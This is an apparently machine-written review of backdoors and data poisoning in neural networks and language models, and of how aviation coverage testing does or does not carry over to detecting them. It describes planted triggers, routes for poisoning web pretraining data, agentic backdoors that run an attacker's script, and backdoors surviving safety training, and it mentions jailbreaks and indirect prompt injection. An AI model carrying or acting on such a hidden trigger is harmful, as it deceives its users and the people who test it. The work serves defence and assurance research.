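# Detecting and removing backdoors in neural networks, and the place of this work in coverage-based assurance

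## What a backdoor is and how poisoned data creates one

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a mark in the corner of an image, a phrase in a prompt, or a condition such as a date or a folder name. The behaviour it sets off is called the target behaviour. For example, the network may put an image in the wrong class, answer a request it would normally refuse, or run a harmful command on a user's computer. Researchers study backdoors mostly by planting them, usually through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants.

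Defenders look for backdoors in the training data, in the finished model and in the model's behaviour while it runs, and they have several ways of trying to remove them. Backdoors also matter to engineers who certify safety-critical software, because they need evidence that a program does what its requirements list and nothing more, and a backdoor clearly violates this condition. Neural networks are usually tested for accuracy on examples kept back from training, but this test gives almost no evidence about whether a network has a backdoor.

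### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long calculation in layers of small units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of numbers, the weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, write this as

N(X) = σ( Σ wᵢ · Nᵢ(X) + b )

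where X is the input, Nᵢ(X) is the value of the i-th neuron in the previous layer, wᵢ is the weight on it, b is the constant and σ is the simple function. A common choice for σ leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into 0. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. A backdoor therefore sits in the weights all the time, but its effect on the activations may show only when the trigger arrives.

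Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a long list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to that list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Later layers receive nearly all their information from earlier layers through it, so it is a natural place to look for traces of a trigger.

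Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token over an enormous amount of text, most of it from the public web. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers usually combine several kinds of further training, together called post-training: supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. Poisoned data can enter at any of these stages.

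### A policy with a hidden condition

A model's policy is the rule that gives, for each input x, a probability for every possible output y. A backdoored model has two such rules and a condition that selects between them:

π(y | x) = p(y | x) if x does not contain the trigger

π(y | x) = q(y | x) if x contains the trigger

The distribution p is close to what honest training would have produced, and q contains the target behaviour. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour. An attacker wants both to be high.

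In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measure how closely a string must match the trigger to activate the backdoor. Their near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs containing a similar but different string on which the model still behaves normally. A high value means the backdoor is harder to find by testing, because even a guess close to the trigger usually produces normal behavior.

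An adversarial example can look like a backdoor attack, but it works even on networks whose training data nobody tampered with. It is an input that somebody has altered, usually only slightly, to make a trained model get it wrong. Usman and colleagues made some with a standard method that shifts each pixel in the direction that raises the model's loss, and accuracy on images of handwritten digits fell from 97.87% to 28.37%. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the pattern first and then trains the network to respond to it, so the same pattern works on almost any input. Since a small change can flip a network's answer in either case, a defender who finds such a change has not yet shown that anyone planted it.

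A network can also learn a shortcut by accident, when some feature of the training data correlates with a certain answer. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a possible case in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with public weights. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no sensitive words, and in 27.2% when the prompt described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It guessed that training for political conformity had given certain names bad associations, which then affected the model's code.

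The size of this effect is also in doubt. The forum user gersonkroiz re-tested the claim in *gersonkroiz's Shortform*, using a separate pass-or-fail rule for each task. A commenter who had questioned the method later accepted it, and concluded that the model wrote insecure code about 85% of the time without trigger words and perhaps slightly more often with them. If CrowdStrike's figures are right, the result still fits the definition of a conditional policy, in a weak form where the trigger words change the probability of insecure code. Someone testing for behaviour that nobody asked for would want to find it whether or not an attacker was involved.

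### The stamped digits

A small experiment by Usman and colleagues shows a backdoor in its simplest form. It used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 greyscale images for training and 10,000 for testing. The researchers stamped a white square in the bottom right corner of the first 600 training images, labelled those images 7, and left the other 59,400 unchanged. The network trained on this set correctly classified 98.63% of the normal test images, but only 10.38% of the test images with the stamp.

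A network that answers 7 every time would get almost exactly this score, because 1,028 images in the MNIST test set, or 10.28%, are sevens. The attack success rate was therefore probably close to 100%.

Ordinary training is enough to create the backdoor. Training lowers the average loss over all 60,000 images, including the 600 stamped ones, where the white square predicts the label perfectly and the digit's shape predicts it poorly. That corner is black in nearly every clean image, so weights that respond only to a bright square there don't raise the loss on the rest of the set. The network can keep classifying digits by their shape and add a response to the square that is strong enough to override the shape.

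Ordinary testing passes this model because the test images come from the same source as the clean training images, and none of them has the square. Suppose that a share s of the test images did have it. Overall accuracy would then be

(1 − s) × clean accuracy + s × accuracy on stamped images

Usman and colleagues tested the network on sets of 1,000 images, and the results follow this formula closely. The network scored 98.52% with no stamped images, 97.70% with ten and 89.60% with a hundred; the formula gives 97.64% and 89.71% for the last two. Even a tester with ten stamped images in a thousand would therefore see accuracy drop by less than one percentage point, and would have to go through the individual errors to notice the square. Comparing accuracy with another network's would not have helped either, because a network with the same arrangement of layers, which the researchers used for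 a separate experiment, scored 96.34%, below the poisoned one.

There is a mathematical reason to expect so little damage on clean inputs. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, consider a training loss that mixes clean data with a fraction ε of poison:

L = (1 − ε) · L_clean + ε · L_poison

If both parts of the loss are smooth and the clean solution is a proper minimum, the poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move raises it only in proportion to ε². With 1% poison, ε² is one in ten thousand. This result is only a guide. In the same paper's pretraining runs, which used random corruption without a trigger and more of it than attack studies use, the damage grew as a non-integer power of ε. The proposed explanation is that the data contain rare, extreme examples.

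### Where the poison gets in

Poisoning is older than backdoors. Halder and colleagues cite 2012 work by Biggio and colleagues that poisoned support vector machines, an earlier kind of classifier, to make them worse in general. Triggers followed in 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, in *BadNets*, planted backdoors in image classifiers, including one that classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The stamped digits follow their method. The *BadNets* attacker controlled the whole training process. Later that year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, by Chen and colleagues, showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor only by adding examples to the training data. About 50 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 90%.

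The web is the most open route for getting poisoned data into a language model's training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random web page ends up in a pretraining set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned. When they inserted text into stored copies of such pages, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of that survived the filters that developers use to drop foreign-language and low-quality pages. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is a manageable number with a program.

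The estimate has weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They never posted on live sites, some of which have protections that a stored page does not show, and they tested only one public set of filters. They also found that text in automated advertisements never reached the training data. When a language model rewrote the pages, a step some developers now use, gibberish strings disappeared but about two thirds of planted factual claims survived.

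*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) argues that researchers in this field often assume, without justification, that an attacker can change the training data, although large developers rarely disclose what they train on. For web text, the figures from Graf and colleagues address much of this objection, since their attacker does not need to see the dataset. The objection is stronger for fine-tuning data. Developers often get this data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors but that few people have studied how practical this would be.

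Many users download a model instead of training one. Anyone can upload a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights, to a public site such as Hugging Face. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that backdoors in shared checkpoints survive standard functional testing. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an outsider's code. In *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, Priyadarshini (2026) reported that a security researcher had poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100.

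An attacker with access to the weights can also change them directly. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* lists several such methods, including BadEdit and MEGen, both from 2024. The attacker may edit neurons that are dormant on normal inputs. A defender who checks only the original training data will miss a backdoor made by editing weights, because it did not come from that data.

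### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to measure the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, large models looked fairly safe because they train on more text. For example, 0.1% of a corpus of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens, far more than an outsider could easily place. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested whether the percentage was the right measure.

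The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the weights and other numbers adjusted during training). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times, with different random seeds.

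A poisoned document consisted of normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is low for text that a language model predicts well and high for random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

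The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The 13-billion-parameter model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this made almost no difference. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training across sizes, after a similar number of poisoned documents. A plausible reason, mentioned in the paper, is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution.

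Smaller experiments had the same result for other behaviours. The team resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the rate. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training step, perhaps because it has to go through a certain number of separate updates. In fine-tuning, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved in the same way.

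Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor, but slowly. The team took Pythia models that switched language almost every time and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. How quickly the attack success rate fell depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. In one run, the rate fell faster at first than in another, but was higher after 3,000 steps. The team declined to generalize from only three such runs.

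The figure of 250 documents may not apply to other backdoors or larger models. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours that are easy to learn and measure, and a more complicated one may need more examples. A model with 13 billion parameters is also far smaller than the leading commercial models. The team did not put its pretrained models through realistic post-training, so the experiment did not show whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive into a finished product.

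### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran that test a year later. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands. When triggered, the agent was meant to download a script from the attacker's address and run it. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which somebody would have to place in text that the agent processes. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which can come up in normal work.

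The table gives the attack success rate after all the post-training, for poison that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose.

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to a success rate of about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% to about 0.35%. If some prompts were more vulnerable than others, the average rate per attempt would be higher. This measure makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it is not directly comparable to an ordinary attack success rate.

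For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, the rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, so the last two stages barely changed it. The rate was low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format, so a tester who checked only then would have found little. Tests of general ability would not have revealed the backdoor either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on ordinary command-line tasks.

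The form of the poisoned data mattered a great deal. When the team used sample conversations instead of prose, the file-path trigger worked on only 3.2% of prompts at 4 billion parameters, and the rare string worked on none. The number of documents also mattered. With 2,500 prose documents, ten times as many as were enough for gibberish, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. This supports the suspicion that 250 documents are enough only for simple behaviours.

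Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size, though they studied a planted preference rather than a triggered backdoor. They made models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters favor one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data shifted the preference by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, 7.4 points of that shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

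The two results can both be right. A planted preference shows up in answers to ordinary questions, and clean fine-tuning trains those answers. But a link between a trigger and a command may never come up in the clean data, in which case nothing corrects it. Hu and colleagues suggest something similar, that post-training teaches the agent to use its tools without correcting what it has learned about the trigger. The trigger cannot be the whole explanation, though, because then the poison in the form of conversations would also have lasted. The studies also differ in model size, post-training and what they measure, and nobody has yet run both kinds of poison through the same pipeline.

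Defenders cannot count on clean post-training to remove a backdoor, and it may even strengthen one. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes models that acquired a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, from poisoned examples that made up less than 1% of the data. The target behaviour was almost absent until reinforcement learning on clean data amplified it. Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors from fine-tuning can also survive safety training.

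### Claims of real incidents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories. In a claimed real-world case, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported in *Poison in the Pipeline* that DeepSeek-R1, without an internet connection, dropped its restrictions when a prompt mentioned Pliny, who publishes prompts for getting around language models' safety rules. They concluded that DeepSeek's training data had included Pliny's public collection, and called this a case of data poisoning in the real world, one of the few they knew of.

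The conclusion is plausible, but it is based on the model's replies, and the training data was unavailable. A model trained on ordinary online discussion of Pliny's methods might respond the same way. Even if the collection was in the data, that would not show that it created a separate, hidden policy, since many other prompts get models to break their rules without any poisoning.

Some observers also blamed poisoned training data when Pliny got Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to produce obscene song lyrics. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes a different explanation from Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks. In his account, the key phrase led the model's search tool to Pliny's page, which supplied the lyrics. Simonovich would call that indirect prompt injection, an attack through text that a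 model looks up while running. If he is right, the lyrics did not come from a backdoor in Qwen's weights.

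## Why test coverage is used to look for behaviour nobody asked for

The network trained on stamped digits passed its accuracy test because none of the test images had the white square. Ordinary software can also pass every test and still contain code for a situation that no test created. Aviation engineers have an established way of looking for such code. Their main guidance document is DO-178C, published in December 2011. It has the same purpose as the earlier edition, DO-178B, which Holloway describes in *Explicate ‘78* (2015) as the primary route to regulatory approval for software on commercial aircraft for about two decades.

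### Tests from requirements, coverage from code

Requirements-based testing means deriving test cases from a written list of what the system must do. Aviation developers write high-level requirements for what the software should do, then refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from directly. Testers write tests for each requirement, using both normal and abnormal inputs, and work out the expected results from the requirement.

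These tests may miss code that has no requirement behind it. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that under DO-178B, engineers run the tests, measure structural coverage, which is the share of the program's internal parts that the tests exercised, and investigate any parts that were missed. Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* adds that testers also measure coverage to know when they can stop.

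Suppose that a pump must be off if the tank is full or the operator has pressed stop, and on otherwise. A programmer writes:

```
on = true
if full or stop:
    on = false
if code == 4711:
    on = true
return on
```

The second "if" has no basis in the requirements. When the input "code" equals 4711, the pump runs even with a full tank. Tests based on the requirements would try a full tank, a pressed stop button, and neither, each with an ordinary value for "code", and the program would pass all three.

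Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests ran. Branch coverage, which DO-178C calls decision coverage, is the share of the decisions' possible outcomes, true or false, that the tests produced. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision, such as "full" or "stop", can by itself change the decision's outcome.

The three pump tests leave a gap on all three measures. But the programmer could also have hidden the override inside the first decision:

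```
on = true
if (full or stop) and code != 4711:
    on = false
return on
```

Now the same three tests run every statement and produce both outcomes of the single decision. Only MC/DC still shows a gap, because the condition on the code was never false. The table gives the coverage for both versions and the software levels at which DO-178B requires each measure. Level A is the strictest.

| Measure | Levels | Separate branch | Override inside the decision |
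|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | A, B, C | 5 of 6 statements | 4 of 4 statements |
| Branch coverage | A, B | 3 of 4 outcomes | 2 of 2 outcomes |
| MC/DC | A | 2 of 3 conditions | 2 of 3 conditions |

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a decision of the same form, which needs four tests for full MC/DC. In the missing test for the pump, the tester presses stop while the code is 4711. The pump is required to be off, but the program leaves it on, so the tester has found the override.

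A decision with n conditions usually needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report aircraft code with more than 36 conditions in one expression. Running every combination of 36 independent conditions at 100 tests per second would take about 22 years.

Tests have to come from the requirements even when they are written to fill a gap in coverage. A tester who worked only from the pump program's source code could write a test with a full tank and code 4711, and copy the expected result, "pump on", from the source code. Coverage would rise and the test would pass, but the override would still be there. Under the guidance, coverage therefore measures how thorough the requirements-based tests are, and tests written from the source code are not an acceptable substitute.

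### What an unexecuted line can mean

*The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (Ashmore and Banks, 2021) gives three possible explanations for incomplete coverage when all tests pass. The software may be right and the requirements incomplete. For example, maintenance staff may need the pump override, in which case somebody should add it to the requirements and test it. The requirements may be right and the software may do something unnecessary, in which case somebody should remove the override. Or both may be right and the testers wrote too few tests.

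The coverage report does not show which explanation is correct. In *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025), the tests of one file ran 62% of its statements and took 39% of its branches. Some of the code that did not run was support functions that the modelling tool Simulink had generated, including one whose name suggests that it checks for invalid numbers. These functions are probably harmless, but they appear in the report the same way a hidden override would, so an engineer has to look at them.

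Hayhurst and colleagues describe a case that fits none of the three explanations. The requirement is "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true, but the programmer types B instead of A. Four tests based on the requirement all pass because the wrong formula gives the right answer each time. These tests would achieve full MC/DC on the correct code, but they don't on the wrong code. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to write the missing test should notice the mistake.

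Ashmore and Banks, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, write that the procedure aims to show that the software satisfies its requirements and that the requirements cover everything the software does. Passing tests support the first claim, and structural coverage supports the second. Even together, they do not guarantee that a program is free of errors.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) proposes certifying learned controllers with the overarching properties, another aviation scheme that makes a similar distinction. The scheme requires that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the implementation is correct, and that any part of the implementation not needed for the intended behaviour has no unacceptable effect. This last property, called innocuity, is more lenient than a ban on unrequested behaviour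 because it allows harmless extras.

### Why code coverage does not carry over to neural networks

According to Ashmore and Banks, coverage works for ordinary software because the requirements are complete, engineers can break them down into small pieces, the program's behaviour is closely tied to the structure of its code, and coverage is easy to measure. They conclude that none of these four properties holds for neural networks.

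Developers use neural networks mainly for problems that they cannot specify completely. For example, nobody can list every grid of pixels that shows a 7. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, say that if developers can state the exact behaviour they want, machine learning is arguably the wrong choice for a safety-related system.

With neural networks, engineers also stop breaking down requirements early, because no programmer translates a requirement into individual weights. Banks and Ashmore suggest treating the training data as an abstract form of the low-level requirements. They list nine properties that engineers would need to check in the data, such as freedom from bias, sufficient quantity and consistency. Their checks for correct meaning include tests for data poisoning.

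On this view, the 600 poisoned images in the stamped-digit experiment would count as low-level requirements, and a network that answers 7 to any image with the square would satisfy them. An engineer would find the problem only by comparing the images with the high-level requirement that each label match the digit. Checking the trained network against its data is therefore not enough to rule out a backdoor if an attacker could have changed the data.

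The most serious obstacle is that a network's structure is only weakly related to its behaviour. A simple image classifier performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single image can run all of its code, including the part that would respond to a backdoor's trigger, such as a white square. One test can therefore achieve full statement coverage without revealing the backdoor. Sun and colleagues point out that a network's control flow does not represent what it has learned. Researchers have tried counting neurons instead of statements, but the relationship between a neuron's activation and the network's behaviour is indirect and poorly understood.

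Some ordinary programs have a milder form of this problem. If a program looks up its answers in a table, the same line of code runs for every entry, so coverage cannot show that one entry is wrong. Ashmore and Banks therefore want a separate requirement for behaviour that depends strongly on data. In a neural network, nearly all the behaviour depends on stored numbers.

The objection about measurement is weaker. Ashmore and Banks note that highly optimised hardware may not make individual activations available, but that developers can often record them on other machines during testing. They also concede that it may be possible to break requirements down to some extent. It is therefore a little too strong to say that "none" of the four properties holds, but the argument does not require all four to fail. If behaviour is not tied to structure, exercising all of the structure gives little evidence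 about whether the network has unrequested behaviour.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that neural networks also break DO-178C's assumption of determinism, that the same input always produces the same output. This is only partly convincing, because a network with fixed weights can be deterministic, but it does apply to language models that choose their words at random from a probability distribution. One passing test is weak evidence for these models, because a single test could easily miss a backdoor that appears in a small share of attempts. Hu and colleagues gave their poisoned agents 32 attempts at each prompt.

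Ashmore and Banks argue that other techniques can partly achieve each aim. To show that a network satisfies its requirements, engineers can specify those requirements in a disciplined way, test or prove that small changes to an input do not alter the answer, and build logical constraints into training. To show that the requirements cover the network's behaviour, they can test failures and attacks as well as expected inputs, use software to infer rules that the network follows, and detect and mitigate backdoors. Ashmore and Banks see other uses for neuron-based measures, such as comparing datasets or monitoring a network while it runs.

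### Where backdoor detection fits

A backdoor could also belong under the aim of satisfying the requirements. A network that reads a stamped 3 as a 7 breaks the requirement to classify digits correctly, just as the pump program breaks its requirement when the code is 4711. But a tester working from the requirement has no reason to put a white square in the corner of an image. To find the backdoor, the tester needs a method that starts from the finished system and looks for behaviour the requirements would not lead anyone to test. Structural coverage does this for code, so it makes sense for Ashmore and Banks to group backdoor detection with it.

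Backdoors in AI agents are an even clearer example of behaviour that requirements don't cover. A coding agent could meet every item in a detailed list of requirements for editing files and running tests, and still have a dangerous backdoor that makes it download a stranger's script when a file path contains a certain company's name.

However, a backdoor search replaces only part of what coverage provides. Coverage is measured against a known total, so if the tests ran 90 of 100 statements, an engineer can read the ten that remain. A backdoor search has no comparable total. When it finds nothing, the engineer knows that one method did not find the kind of trigger it looks for, but not how much of the network's behaviour is still unexamined. The engineer also cannot read a trigger condition in the network's weights, as they can in the first pump program, where the line just above the unexecuted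 statement shows the number that sets off the override.

Backdoors are only one kind of unrequested behaviour. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another that had no trigger. A model can also learn a shortcut by accident, such as the possible link between political terms and insecure code in DeepSeek-R1, and this may only slightly change the probability of a bad answer. A search for a small pattern that reliably forces one output could miss both. A clean result from a backdoor search is therefore some evidence that the requirements cover the behaviour, but it does not rule out these other kinds.

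*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes measuring coverage against the system's specifications and hazards instead of its internal structure. Engineers would describe the relevant objects, relations and events in a symbolic model of the world, and check whether the tests exercised them. They would also count known failure modes and test close to the limits of safe operation. This is a sensible way to look for accidents that people can foresee, but the tests could reach full coverage without including something nobody thought to model, such as a small sticker on a stop sign.

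### Making a network's requirements testable

Ashmore and Banks say that neural networks have no set of requirements that is accurate, complete, unambiguous and verifiable. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) accept that the requirements are incomplete, but show that testers can still check individual ones. Each requirement states what the network shall do if a precondition holds. For example, if a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, the driving network shall not accelerate.

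The researchers based this rule on Virginia's law against following too closely, and deliberately made it weaker than the law. Ten metres is closer than the law allows, and the rule forbids accelerating but never requires braking. A network that breaks the rule therefore also breaks the law, but the rule doesn't catch all illegal driving.

The difficulty is to find test images that match the precondition, since nobody can define "in the same lane" in terms of pixels. RBT4DNN gets around this in three steps:

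1. Software labels the training images with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "within 10 metres".
2. The testers select the images that match a precondition and fine-tune an image generator on them.
3. The generator produces new images, the network processes them, and a simple check, such as whether the acceleration is zero or less, decides whether each test passes.

The main experiments used 19 requirements for networks that classified handwritten digits, detected eyeglasses in photographs of faces, or drove a simulated car. Automatic classifiers judged that 91.9% of the generated images matched their preconditions. The team generated 1,000 images per requirement, repeated this ten times, and found failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. The digit classifier was 99.49% accurate on the standard test images, but failed more often on very thick sevens than on the other kinds of digit in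 the requirements. Classifiers of animal photographs had pass rates between 93.7% and 99.5% on four further requirements.

Some of the failures were false alarms, where the generated image did not match the precondition. The paper puts the false positive rate below 11.5% of all tests, rather than of failed tests. One requirement was that the car accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was close ahead. The researchers inspected 30 failures of this requirement and found a vehicle too close in every one. After they retrained the generator on a better selection of images, only one of 1,000 tests failed, and that was also a false alarm. So probably no more than 16 requirements had real failures.

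Other failures were more informative. The driving network often failed to slow down for a red light, and in the failing images the light was far down the road. Testing had exposed a gap in the requirement, and Mozumder and colleagues suggest that a developer might add a distance limit to it. For the eyeglasses detector, a comparison of failed and passed images suggested that the person's gender affected the answer. The paper shows only a few images of each kind, so the evidence is slight, but it suggests that requirements-based tests can sometimes uncover a shortcut that nobody was looking for.

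RBT4DNN's tests are less likely to uncover a backdoor, because they are meant to be realistic images that resemble the training data, and an attacker can choose a trigger that is rare or absent there. A generator trained on the poisoned digits might sometimes produce the white square, which appeared in 1% of the images, but one trained on a clean copy would be unlikely to. The researchers suggest a future version that measures how thoroughly the tests cover each precondition. Even then, a trigger that none of the preconditions describes could remain untested.

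## Whether neuron coverage can reveal a backdoor

In 2017, Pei and colleagues released DeepXplore, a testing tool that introduced neuron coverage. This measure counts the neurons that tests activate, much as statement coverage counts the lines of code they run. Other researchers soon added stricter measures. Usman and colleagues compared the main measures and also tried them on the network they had poisoned with stamped digits.

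### What the measures count

Each measure defines a list of conditions on the activations. Coverage is the share of these conditions that at least one test input meets. In the table, a is a neuron's activation for one test input and t is a threshold that the tester chooses. "Low" and "high" are that neuron's lowest and highest activations on the training data.

| Measure | Conditions for each neuron |
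|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (NC) | a > t |
| K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) | a falls in each of K equal sections between low and high |
| Top-K neuron coverage (TKNC) | a is among the K highest activations in its layer |
| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | a < low; a > high |
| Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) | a > high |

Suppose a layer in a digit classifier has three neurons. One responds to horizontal strokes, one to loops and one to bright pixels in the bottom right corner. A tester runs three clean images through the classifier and compares the neurons' activations with their ranges on clean training images.

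| | Strokes | Loops | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of a 7 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Image of an 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Image of a 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Range in training | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0, every neuron is active for at least one image, so NC is 3/3, or 100%. KMNC with K = 2 splits each neuron's range in half, which gives six conditions. The strokes neuron reaches both halves with 0.9 and 0.2, the loops neuron with 0.8 and 0, and the corner neuron with 0.3 and 0.1. KMNC is therefore 6/6, also 100%. SNAC is 0/3, because no activation exceeds its neuron's range.

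Suppose the network has a backdoor in which a white square raises the corner neuron to 2, and the next layer outputs 7 whenever that neuron exceeds 1. The three clean images still give full coverage on two measures without triggering the backdoor. An image stamped with the square would raise SNAC to 1/3, but a tester who already had such an image could see the network's wrong answer without measuring coverage.

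The result changes if the tester takes the ranges from the poisoned training data. The corner neuron's range is then 0 to 2, and the clean images never reach its upper half. KMNC falls to 5/6, and the uncovered section is the one where the backdoor operates, much like the unexecuted line in the pump program. But in a real network, this would be one of many uncovered sections. Usman and colleagues measured a KMNC of 59.10% with K = 1,000 for LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, on the standard test images, so the tests missed about 41% of the sections.

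Sun and colleagues adapted modified condition/decision coverage to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. A neuron i in one layer plays the part of the condition, and a neuron j in the next layer plays the part of the decision. Two tests together cover the pair if

change(i) and change(j) and, for every other neuron h in i's layer, no change(h)

In the strictest version, sign-sign coverage, a neuron counts as changed if its weighted sum switches between negative and non-negative. Three other versions, sign-value, value-sign and value-value, instead accept a large enough change in value for one or both neurons.

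An example from the same paper shows that a covered pair is weaker evidence than it sounds. Three neurons feed a fourth through the weights 2, −7 and 1. One input gives them the activations 0.4, 0 and 0, so the fourth neuron's sum is 0.8. Another gives 0, 2 and 0, so the sum is −14. Only the first of the three neurons changed sign, so it counts as having independently affected the fourth. But switching off that neuron alone would have lowered the sum only to 0, which counts as non-negative. The sum became negative because the second neuron rose from 0 to 2, a change that the sign rule does not count.

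### Coverage of the poisoned digit classifier

Usman and colleagues drew 1,000 clean test images and measured the poisoned network's coverage on them. They then replaced 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10% of the images with stamped ones and measured coverage again, using 14 settings in all. They repeated each experiment five times and averaged the results.

| Measure | Setting | Coverage as the stamped share grew |
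|---|---|---|
| KMNC | K = 10, K = 1,000 | Rose |
| TKNC | K = 1,000 | Rose |
| TKNC | K = 10 | Fell |
| NBC, SNAC | One setting each | Rose |
| NC | t = 0 | Stayed at 100% |
| NC | t = 0.2, t = 0.75 | Almost no change |
| NC | t = 0.5 | Fell slightly |
| Condition/decision | Sign-sign | Stayed at 0% |
| Condition/decision | Value-value | Stayed at 100% |
| Condition/decision | Sign-value, value-sign | Fell slightly |

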